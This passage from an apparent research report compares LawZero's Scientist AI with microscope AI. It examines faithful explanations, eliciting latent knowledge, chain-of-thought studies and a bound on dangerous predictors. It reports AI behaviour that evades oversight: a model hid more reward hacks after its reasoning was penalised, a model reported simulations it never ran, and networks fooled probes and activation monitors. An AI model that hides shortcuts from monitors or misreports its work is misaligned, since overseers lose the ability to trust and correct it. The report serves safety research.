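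The test with separate conversations is more relevant to a Scientist AI because the 2025 design keeps no memory between queries. The system can't check a new answer against earlier ones, so its consistency would have to come from training that penalizes contradictions. Filbry and colleagues show that current language models lack consistency across separate conversations, but didn't try such training.

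They then compared the models' updated beliefs with exact Bayesian answers in an invented world of proteins. The prompt listed eight possible protein classes, their prior probabilities, and the exact rules by which each class produces experimental results. The models chose experiments, saw the results and stated new probabilities. The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the hypotheses:

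KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the exact probability and q is the model's. If two hypotheses each have an exact probability of 0.5, a model that assigns them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.51, while one that assigns them 0.999 and 0.001 has a divergence of 2.76. The divergence is therefore especially large when a model dismisses a hypothesis too early.

None of the five models tested without step-by-step reasoning updated accurately. Their errors also affected which experiments they chose. By the end, they gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact Bayesian program choosing its own experiments did. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B found the correct class as well as the Bayesian program did.

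A harder version required simulation because the probabilities had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but, when it couldn't run code, sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python, it matched the Bayesian program.

Reasoning models with tools can therefore do the calculation well when someone gives them the hypotheses, the priors and the rules. A Predictor would have to work these out itself. Filbry and colleagues tested something closer to this with a game of 20 questions about animals, in which the models estimated how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped there too, but even the best model stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions. Each model was scored against probabilities calculated from its own estimates, so it could score perfectly and still be wrong about animals. Coherence doesn't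 guarantee calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 are true.

### Whether stated priors predict which hypotheses survive

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) recorded how the beliefs of a language model, GPT-5.5, changed during research. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol requires an agent to state a probability for each hypothesis when proposing it, and to attach evidence whenever it changes that probability. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. Without the protocol, the same model spent 83% of its research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief.

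The agent's tasks were to find out which crystal structures a fixed simulation program favors for three families of compounds, and why. It proposed between 10 and 20 hypotheses for each. The hypotheses it later supported, refuted or shelved had largely overlapping starting probabilities, so a middling starting probability was a poor guide to the outcome. For example, the agent gave one explanation a starting probability of 0.45 and raised it to 0.83 after two tests, while another began at 0.50 and fell to 0.14.

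The final probabilities of supported and refuted hypotheses were clearly separated, but the thresholds guarantee a gap between them. Takahara and Mizoguchi take the separation as a sign that evidence, not the initial guess, decided the outcome. Some beliefs also crossed 0.5, in both directions and in all three tasks, which is more informative than the gap.

No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high priors only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it may have tested those hypotheses too leniently. Many of them also merged earlier hypotheses that the agent had already tested. Merged hypotheses therefore started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, while entirely new ones started at 0.35.

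The final rules correctly predicted the preferred structures of some compounds the agent hadn't examined. But the same language model proposed the hypotheses, certified the evidence and stated the probabilities, and the protocol didn't use Bayes' rule to calculate those probabilities. The study therefore concerns a language-model agent that keeps good records, and it can't show how well calibrated a trained Predictor would be. Measuring that calibration would require many hypotheses whose truth the testers know and the system doesn't, such as the altered laws that Huang and colleagues hid in their simulations.

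## Whether stated hypotheses match the computation behind the predictions

Even a perfectly calibrated Predictor might not compute its predictions the way its explanations describe. The note about gravity attached to the ellipse-fitting network was true, but the network hadn't used gravity. A Scientist AI could have a similar mismatch because it can answer a question in two ways, and only one of them uses the statements a person reads.

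### Two routes to a number

Suppose the astronomer asks whether a comet will break up as it passes the sun. Call this y, and call the observations so far x. The direct answer is the network's own estimate of Q(y|x), the probability of y given x. The explained answer goes through a latent statement z, such as "the comet's core is more than a kilometer wide":

Q(y|x) = Σ_z Q(z|x) · Q(y|x,z)

The sum has one term for z being true and one for z being false. Say the Predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to the core being that wide, 0.2 to a breakup if it is, and 0.7 to a breakup if it isn't. The explained answer is then:

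0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30

If the direct answer is 0.6, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and the stated reasoning can't have produced the 0.6. If the direct answer is also 0.30, the network may still have ignored the core and instead learned that about 30% of comets passing this close to the sun break up. Agreement is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for the direct answer to be based on z as stated.

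She can learn more by asking about other comets. If one passes just as close but is probably small, so that Q(z|x) is 0.1, the explained answer rises to 0.65, while a network that uses distance alone still outputs 0.30. But such comparisons won't reveal every substitute for the stated hypothesis. If the network uses brightness, and bright comets in the records nearly always had wide cores, the two answers will agree until an unusually bright small comet turns up.

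In the explained route, ordinary code multiplies and adds the numbers, so the answer of 0.30 depends on z in the way the formula shows. The explanation is faithful for that last step, but each of the three numbers is itself a direct answer whose origin is hidden. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write Q(y|x) for both kinds of answer. A user would need to know which kind she has, because an explanation attached to a direct answer is not guaranteed to be faithful even for that step.

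### Why LawZero expects explanations to do real work

The 2026 paper argues that training ties the explanations to the predictions. The explained answer is calculated from the probabilities of latent statements, so training adjusts them when that answer is wrong. In the comet example, lowering the probability of a wide core by one percentage point raises the answer by half a point. If comets like this one broke up more often than predicted, training would lower that probability from its current 0.8 or raise one of the other two numbers. The same statements also help to explain many other records, and training penalizes contradictions among them.

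Those other records are important, because training could remove a mismatch in the wrong way. With a direct answer of 0.6 and an explained answer of 0.30, it could leave the direct answer alone and cut the probability of a wide core to 0.2:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.60

The numbers now agree, but only because training changed the explanation to fit the answer. Such a change is harder to make when the width of the core also affects other things the Predictor has to get right, such as how much gas the comet gives off. The fewer other predictions a statement affects, the more easily training can adjust it to fit one answer.

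Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion "must violate the probabilistic consistency constraints", but this isn't always true. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the comet's discoverer was left-handed", and the Predictor gives a 0.30 chance of a breakup whether or not that is true. The explained answer is then 0.30 however likely the statement is, so the probabilities are consistent. This particular failure is fairly harmless, because the astronomer can see from the two equal numbers that the statement makes no difference to the prediction.

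A harder case is a relevant statement that has sensible probabilities but that the direct route never used. The penalties act on probabilities, and a network can get those right for reasons nobody has stated. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also want explanations to have "internal coherence", measured by the joint probability of their statements, but this doesn't solve the problem. If one statement has a probability of 0.8 and a second has 0.9 given the first, their joint probability is 0.72, whether or not the forecast depended on either.

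### Whether the words keep their meaning

So far the astronomer has assumed that the system uses "more than a kilometer wide" in the same sense as she does. LawZero argues that a hidden meaning would fit the data worse. The 2026 paper calls this semantic anchoring, and the argument can be quantified.

Suppose the system used the phrase to mean "people describe this comet as big". Wherever people describe comets accurately, the two meanings predict much the same records. They come apart on, for example, radar measurements of comets that people had misjudged. If the ordinary meaning gives each of these measurements a probability of 0.9 and the hidden one gives it 0.5, each measurement costs the hidden meaning extra bits:

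log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85

A hundred such measurements favor the ordinary meaning over the alternative by 85 bits, which makes the alternative extremely improbable. Two measurements favor the ordinary meaning by only 1.7 bits, a factor of about three.

The strength of the argument therefore depends much more on how many records distinguish the two meanings than on how many contain the phrase. For example, a million people repeating that a comet is big would add almost nothing.

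Under the paper's proposal, when the data don't settle what a statement means, the Predictor should remain uncertain between the readings. If two readings are equally plausible and would give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, it should answer 0.6. That is cautious, but unless the Explainer lists the two readings as separate statements, the astronomer can't tell from 0.6 that the doubt is about the statement's meaning and not about the comet.

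LawZero's safety argument can hold despite isolated errors of meaning, because the harms it considers would require many errors in the same direction. Someone trying to learn a law of nature is more vulnerable to such errors, because she may learn the wrong law if the meaning of one term has drifted.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The hidden meaning "what people would conclude from the evidence" is especially hard to rule out because it agrees with the truth wherever people judge correctly, which includes most of the cases anyone can check. Telling it apart from the truth is the core of the eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem.

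In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal after the diamond is gone. To predict that picture for the right reasons, the network has to represent the tampering internally, but people who watch the predicted video see only what looks like a safe diamond.

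An obvious remedy is to add a second output, a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and his coauthors point out that two very different reporters would get perfect scores in this training, so the scores can't distinguish them. A "direct translator" looks up the diamond's location in the network's own model and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. But when the thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. And if people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

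The researchers considered many ways of favoring the translator and found a possible failure for each. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes rewarding answers that change with the predicting network's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore any change people couldn't see. But a reporter could earn this reward by randomizing its answers.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about systems whose answers are scored by a grader during training. If the grader makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every system capable enough to get the best score under all conditions will simulate the grader. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce either an honest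 system or a simulator. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each is. The authors, one of whom also worked on LawZero's 2026 paper, state that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

The proof does not rule out LawZero's approach, because Scientist AI is supposed to favor the shortest of the theories that fit equally well. Nobody grades its latent statements, so the outcome depends on whether the honest reading is in fact shorter. Separating "this author wrote X" from "X" helps, since the system can already express what people believe without using X for it. But most of its records are things people said, so it has to model people's beliefs anyway, and reusing that model to interpret X might take few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the honest reading to be shorter, but they don't estimate by how much.

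Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and people divide the world into the same variables. In the vault example, translation is easy even if the variables differ somewhat. The network might record what is at each point in space, and "inside the vault" would then be a simple function of those records. But people may have no words for other things a network has learned. The 2026 Scientist AI paper concedes that latent statements can express only the part of the Predictor's beliefs that fits into language, and that internal representations that can't reach the Explainer may contain other beliefs. The paper says its safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution to ELK. As a source of knowledge, though, the system would be incomplete where it had gone furthest beyond existing concepts.

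### What experiments on chains of thought have found

No trained Predictor exists to test, but language models are a rough comparison. They can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. As with latent statements, the answer may not depend on this written reasoning.

The early tests used hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models wrote detailed justifications for them. In a 2025 study, researchers put an answer into the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose it, though they would often have chosen something else without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The review also describes models that make a mistake in a written step of a maths problem and still reach the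 right answer without writing a correction.

Such percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. *Lie to Me* (2026), a hint study covering several families of models, put overall faithfulness at 69.7% with one automatic classifier and at 82.6% with another. The classifiers' results differed most for hints that encouraged the model to go along with the user's opinion.

A Scientist AI could fail in the same way while its numbers stayed coherent. Suppose the comet observations include a remark by a famous astronomer that the comet is doomed. The Predictor reads the remark each time it answers one of the narrower questions. It might raise the chance of a breakup from 0.2 to 0.4 for a wide core and from 0.7 to 0.9 for a narrow one:

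0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

The explanation still mentions only the core, although the remark moved the answer from 0.30 to 0.50. If the remark is good evidence, the answer may be right, but the explanation leaves out the reason for it. The astronomer could discover this omission by asking again without the remark.

Hint studies look for causes that the model left out, while other experiments test whether the steps it did write have any effect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They analyzed 21,238 continuations from the language model Gemma-2-9B.

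| Task | Accuracy without tampering | Tampering led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy problems, the model nearly always got the right answer despite the false step. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others, so they also tested the missing combinations. False statements misled the model in only 6.5% of the school problems, while changed numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. Task difficulty seems to matter far more than the kind of error. A second model showed the same pattern, and a third, trained specifically to reason, showed a weaker version of it.

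The experiment measures whether a written step constrains what the model writes next. As Jia and Mu acknowledge, it can't show where the original step came from. A model that ignores a planted error may also still have used the correct step it first wrote.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of invented facts to follow, such as "the tutor of Blick is Grunkum", with two to six links between the question and the answer. The models wrote down each intermediate name. The researchers then replaced a model's activations at one of those names with activations from a run in which that step had a different result. Because they had written all the facts, they knew which new final answer should follow.

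In the language model Qwen3-4B, the replacement changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when it was made at a random place. When the researchers instead edited the written name and let the model carry on, the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that editing text overstates faithfulness, because a model may respond to a changed sentence that it wouldn't otherwise have used. Part of the gap could also come from the replacement method, since even replacing the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time.

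The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its written steps less, and its rate fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six. This seems to contradict Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more when tasks are hard. But a longer chain of lookups is a different kind of difficulty, and the length made almost no difference for the larger model. Both studies used small models, so neither shows how today's strongest models behave.

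In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most like a comparison of the Predictor's two routes. They had five language models answer questions directly and again after a chain of thought, and kept only the cases in which the two answers agreed. These cases correspond to both of the Predictor's routes giving 0.30. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active just before each answer.

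The overlap was generally high, but it barely predicted how much the shared features affected the answer. Of the cases with above-average overlap, 54% showed an above-average causal effect, compared with the 50% expected if overlap were irrelevant. To measure that effect, the researchers removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by nearly as much as when they removed the same number of the most active features, while removing random features that the two runs didn't share had almost no effect. In a case study, some of the influential shared concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

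So the two routes have something important in common inside these models, but it may not be the reasoning. The researchers compared the two runs at a point where both were about to give the same answer, so some of the shared features may simply represent that answer. The doubts about sparse autoencoders from earlier in the report also apply to this study.

### Tests for a Scientist AI

Latent statements are easier to test than a chain of thought because they come with numbers. A researcher testing a chain of thought can usually predict only that an answer should change, but in the comet example she can also calculate by how much.

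| What the researcher changes | What the direct answer should do if it rests on core width |
|---|---|
| Adds evidence that lowers the probability of a wide core from 0.8 to 0.3 | Rise from 0.30 to 0.55 |
| Replaces the internal representation of core width with the one for a narrow core | Rise from 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Makes the network unlearn that narrow cores break up more easily | Become the same for comets with wide and narrow cores |
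| Translates the observations into another language | Stay at 0.30 |

The first test needs no access to the network's internals. The added evidence must bear on the breakup only through the core, so the researcher should ask again for the other two probabilities and check that they are still 0.2 and 0.7. But this test works by editing text, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results suggest that it will be too easy to pass. A network that had ignored the core might start using it once a new sentence draws attention to it.

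The second test avoids that problem but is much harder to carry out. In the lookup experiment, the models wrote down each step, so the researchers knew where to make the replacement. When the Predictor answers directly, it writes no steps, so someone would first have to find where the network represents the width of the core, if it does at all. That requires the tools of microscope AI.

The third test removes knowledge instead of changing a statement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that this kind of test and text editing give related but different results about faithfulness. It also warns that training a model to do well on one measure may not improve the others. This warning applies to Scientist AI, whose training would penalize incoherence, so researchers would learn more from tests that played no part in the training.

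The fourth test is one of several that Bengio and colleagues propose for checking that statements keep their meaning. Another checks whether the Predictor respects entailment. For instance, it shouldn't give "the core is more than two kilometers wide" a higher probability than "the core is more than one kilometer wide". A human simulator could pass all of these tests, because people's beliefs about comets also stay the same when translated and mostly respect entailment.

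To separate honest answers from imitation, researchers need statements that people once misjudged and later settled. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of something hidden that became observable. Astronomers inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Researchers could train a Predictor only on records up to some date and ask it about matters that were still hidden then. Its answers would be informative where most writers of the time were confident and mistaken, since a simulator would repeat their error. The old records would also need to contain enough evidence for the right answer, or an honest Predictor would get it wrong too.

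## How each channel can mislead its reader

A mismatch between an explanation and a computation can be an innocent error, which the astronomer may catch with a few tests. Deception is harder to catch because, if training favors accounts that look right to her, it will also tend to favor accounts that pass her tests. How likely this is depends on who selects what she sees, what training rewards, and how much a false account worsens the score that training tries to improve.

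| What the reader relies on | Who selects what she sees | Training pressure on it | Cost of a false account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's chain of thought | The model | Rewards for the final answer, sometimes for the text too | Often none |
| A Scientist AI's latent statements | The Explainer | Fit to the records and consistency with other statements | Contradictions elsewhere, if the statement has many ties to the data |
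| Internals, with the tool kept out of training | The researcher | None aimed at the tool | Capacity spent on something that improves no prediction |
| Internals, with the tool used in training | The researcher | Rewards for looking right to the tool | Possibly less than for a true account |

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A language model that writes its own chain of thought also determines what the text leaves out. If training scores only the final answer, it neither penalizes nor rewards a false account as long as the answer is right. If the score also depends on the text, training can reward or penalize a false account even when the answer is right.

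Google disclosed such a case in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that only recognizes the test cases.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

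| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks never mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, but the model produced more hacks than before and left about four times as many unmentioned. Mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, so the model apparently still admitted most of its hacks but used fewer of the telltale words.

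In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This evidence is from one small run, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. The drop itself is easy to explain, because a model can avoid such a penalty either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing the words that reveal it. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

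Written reasoning may become harder to monitor even if training never penalizes the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, and training on text generated by other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

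Developers can also overlook this kind of control. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Having this ability doesn't mean that a model uses it to conceal anything.

### No reward for the effects of an answer

LawZero replies that a Scientist AI would never be rewarded for the effects of its answers. Under the rule Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, neither the measure of error nor the choice between saved versions of the Predictor may depend on the effects of releasing its answers. Developers who released two versions and kept the one with happier users would break this rule. Later observations of an answer's effects can enter the training data of a future version, but only as ordinary records.

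Rewarding accuracy alone wouldn't prevent manipulation, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast of that chance, for forecasts between 25% and 75%. Suppose a Predictor forecasts 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Every forecast is correct, yet the marker drifts to 5 and stays near it.

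Training that ignores the effects of forecasts does not favor a Predictor that steers the marker to 5 over one that steers it to −5. A Predictor that treats left and right alike must give mirrored forecasts at 3 and −3, such as 25% and 75%, so it cannot steer the marker to 5, which requires 75% at both. But the paper acknowledges that such a Predictor could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on how symmetrical the situation is. An individual Predictor may also lean to one side by mistake, since the rule applies to the training process and not to every network it produces.

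In a Scientist AI that follows the rule, no grader would penalize a latent statement for what it reveals. But Google's penalty affected the reasoning by accident, and a programming mistake at LawZero could break the rule in the same way. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal version of the rule is hard to verify from a system's behavior, so someone would have to inspect the training code.

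The Explainer would still choose what the astronomer reads. In the comet example, the 0.30 chance of a breakup came from a statement about the width of the core. The Explainer could instead have proposed "the comet has passed the sun before". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.5, with a 0.1 chance of a breakup if it is true and 0.5 if it is false:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

A consistent Predictor gives the same answer whichever statement the Explainer picks. A biased Explainer could therefore leave the astronomer with the wrong idea of why comets break up, even though every number she sees is correct. To guard against this, she can give the Predictor her own statements and compare how much each one matters.

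### Hidden agendas in the theories

A theory might also contain a false clause that serves some agenda. Suppose one theory states the law of gravity and a second adds "except that comets on course for the Earth always break up before they reach it". If the data include no such comets, both theories fit equally well, but anyone who relied on the second would ignore a real danger.

In this case the length penalty determines the two theories' relative weights. A clause that takes 10 bits to write divides a theory's prior probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the theory with the clause gets just under 0.1% of the combined weight. If the plain theory gives a certain comet a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and the other gives it a 0% chance, the weighted average is still 49.95%. A clause this specific would probably need many more than 10 bits, which would reduce its influence further.

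If the longer theory also contained a real discovery that made each record 1% more probable, it would make up the 10-bit penalty after about 700 records. The same theory without the false clause would still be 1,024 times as probable, but that matters only if the system finds it, so the argument depends on the search as well as on the prior.

Bengio and colleagues extend this reasoning from single clauses to whole schemes. They expect only a small fraction of possible theories to contain causal mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan, because most theories lack the necessary coordination. This is plausible for a broad prior. But records of human life include many people with hidden agendas, so a good theory of those records has to describe such people anyway, and adding another schemer might take few extra bits.

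### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The length penalty shapes the posterior that the Predictor is trained to match, but it doesn't act directly on the Predictor's weights. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a goal could in principle form in those weights. The network might then produce coherent explanations while shifting the answers that matter for safety. Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, whether the danger comes from such a goal or from ordinary errors.

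A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The program that withholds harmful answers relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate the harm repeatedly, in ways that support each other.

The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands by their training error and uses two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. Then:

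P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

Suppose at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad = 50. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most 50 × 0.000001, or one in 20,000. If C_bad were 500,000, the bound would be 50%.

A trained Predictor must fall into some band, and in every band the dangerous share is at most C_bad · R_shell, so the overall probability can't be higher. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either of them in practice.

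For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be:

0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

The paper offers this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But linked errors would change the result enormously. A single mistaken belief, such as "gradual persuasion is harmless", could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band held that belief, R_shell would be at least 0.01. Neural networks generalize from one case to similar ones, so linked errors seem more realistic than independent ones. Such a belief would also cause errors on other questions and might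 move the Predictor to a band with more training error, but R_shell has to be small in every band.

R_shell is also hard to estimate by sampling. Networks with random weights predict almost nothing well, so random draws would practically never land in the bands where trained Predictors end up. The paper suggests training many networks and searching them for dangerous behavior. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

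The case for a small C_bad depends on the rule against rewarding effects. Without such rewards, training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors. It could still favor them by accident if danger tends to accompany something that training does reward. For example, a Predictor has to model manipulative people well to predict what they will do, and nobody knows whether that skill makes the Predictor itself more likely to manipulate people.

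Even a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe only under a further condition, because many answers that each pass the check could together cause serious harm. The theorem also doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers or agents that others build around the Predictor. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it doesn't protect the astronomer from a single misleading explanation of a comet.

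### Reading internals with a tool kept out of training

With microscope AI, the astronomer chooses which layer to inspect and which tool to use. The activations she reads are the numbers the network calculates with, and nobody trained the network to present them to a reader. If training scores only the predicted positions of planets, her probe's findings don't affect the score, so training doesn't directly reward misleading activations.

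A false signal would also be hard to maintain. If some weights produced a misleading value for the planet's distance that the probe could read but the forecast didn't use, changing those weights wouldn't affect the prediction error, so training wouldn't preserve the signal. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. A weight that shrinks by 0.01% per step, with nothing counteracting the shrinkage, falls to less than 1% of its original size after 50,000 steps.

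This removes only one cause of misleading readings. Overlapping features and merged concepts can still confuse the reader, but they arise from how the network stores information and aren't adapted to what she finds convincing.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* limits Olah's hopes for auditing to AIs that are not actively trying to deceive the tools. A network trained only on planetary positions is very unlikely to try. A language model trained on much of the internet was probably trained on text about interpretability tools, and if it had also acquired goals of its own, it might hide them even though nobody trained it to. The fuller version of microscope AI uses the tools to check for such goals, so the check is least reliable when a model has them and is hiding them.

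### Bringing the tool into training

Researchers can check finished networks with a tool and discard those that fail. Suppose 200 of 1,000 networks have a serious fault and the tool catches 180 of them. Of the 820 that pass, 20 have faults the tool can't detect, so the share of faulty networks falls from 20% to 2.4%. If the researchers then adjust their training method until every network passes, they may be selecting for faults the tool misses.

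The pressure is much stronger when the tool's reading becomes part of the training score. Suppose the astronomer is tired of networks that fit ellipses and wants one that uses gravity. She adds a penalty of 0.1 times the error of a probe that looks for the sun's pull. With noisy data, the ellipse-fitter forecasts slightly better than a network that uses the pull, as in the experiment by Liu's group. The scores might then look like this, with lower totals being better:

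| What the network does | Prediction error | Probe error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits ellipses, with no pull for the probe to find | 1.0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Predicts from the pull | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fits ellipses and calculates the pull only for the probe | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The third network gets the best score. The extra calculation takes only simple arithmetic on successive positions. The probe now succeeds, although the forecast doesn't use gravity. Activation patching would expose this, because changing the supposed gravitational pull would leave the forecast unchanged. But this would work only as long as the astronomer didn't include patching results in the training score.

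Olah and his coauthors raised this danger early, in an essay quoted in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. They proposed using interpretability tools to give a network feedback on how it reaches its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work, but warned that optimizing a model to look right in the interface "may lead to the model fooling us".

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi turns the warning into a rule. Developers may train on a system's final output, but never on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method. Otherwise they lose the ability to see what the system is doing where they most need it. The rule also covers chains of thought, and Google's accident shows the predicted effect. Researchers have also trained networks to hide information from monitors that read activations.

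The rule gives up the feedback Olah's group hoped would make networks more transparent. A less strict policy would train with one tool and reserve a different one for checking. This helps only if deception that gets past the first tool doesn't also get past the second, which is doubtful when both detect the same kind of feature.

### The reader's own mistakes

A microscope can mislead even if nothing in training favors deception, because the reader has to interpret what she sees. Suppose the astronomer labels a feature "strong pull". The label sounds right and matches what she hoped to find, but the feature only responds to the large gaps between successive positions that come with fast motion near the sun. The wrong label doesn't affect the network's score, so further training won't correct it. If a language model writes the label, she again depends on a written explanation.

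Large dictionaries also produce matches by chance. If she compares 16,384 features with the sun's pull, using a threshold that one in 1,000 unrelated features passes, she should expect about 16 false matches. If one feature really represents the pull, only about one match in 17 is correct. Repeating the comparison on fresh data would remove nearly all the chance matches, but the feature that responds to large gaps would pass again because it really is linked to the pull.

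Olah's group worked on a way to measure how often readers go wrong, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls the auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another then tries to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah hoped that researchers who could succeed against a human opponent would also be able to find real faults. The game tests readers' judgment against a known answer, but it can't show how well they would do against a network that training had shaped to mislead them.

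A colleague could test the astronomer the same way by giving her a network he built to use a pull proportional to 1/d^1.9. If she reports an inverse-square law, she has read her own expectation into the network.

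## How far each approach depends on progress in interpretability

The colleague's test works only if the astronomer's tools can distinguish an exponent of 1.9 from one of 2. If they can't, she learns no law from his network or from any other. Microscope AI therefore depends completely on interpretability. A Scientist AI would depend on it less, though its probabilities would still come from an unreadable network.

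| If interpretability research… | Microscope AI | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| stalls at today's level | Yields an occasional lead, such as fragment length in Alzheimer's disease. With no tools at all it would yield nothing, because people learn only from what they can read in the network. | Still answers questions. People must trust the Predictor on the strength of arguments about its training and tests of its behaviour. |
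| succeeds in part | Yields separate discoveries. People can test each one on the world without understanding the rest of the network. | Gains some checks. Inspectors can find faults but can't rule them out, because a fault may sit in a part they can't read. |
| succeeds fully | Yields everything the network has learned, which may still not include the law behind the data. | Lets people check whether the Predictor uses its stated hypotheses or hides a goal. Written statements lose some of their advantage, because people could read an ordinary network too. |

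If interpretability stalls, Scientist AI has to rely heavily on arguments about training. Bengio and colleagues (2026) ask for epistemic caution, which a Predictor violates when it is confident without good reason, for example by giving a probability above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9. They prove that such answers become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior. They also acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some unusual questions.

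Behavioural tests can catch some of these failures. For example, the consistency test in *Latent Coherence* would work on a Predictor without anyone looking inside it, although a consistent Predictor can still be wrong.

Inspection would matter more for the short-term version that Bengio and colleagues planned in 2025, because a fine-tuned frontier model could keep the tendency to imitate people. The main arguments for trusting the Predictor therefore don't apply to the version LawZero could build soonest.

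### Why partial success helps one more than the other

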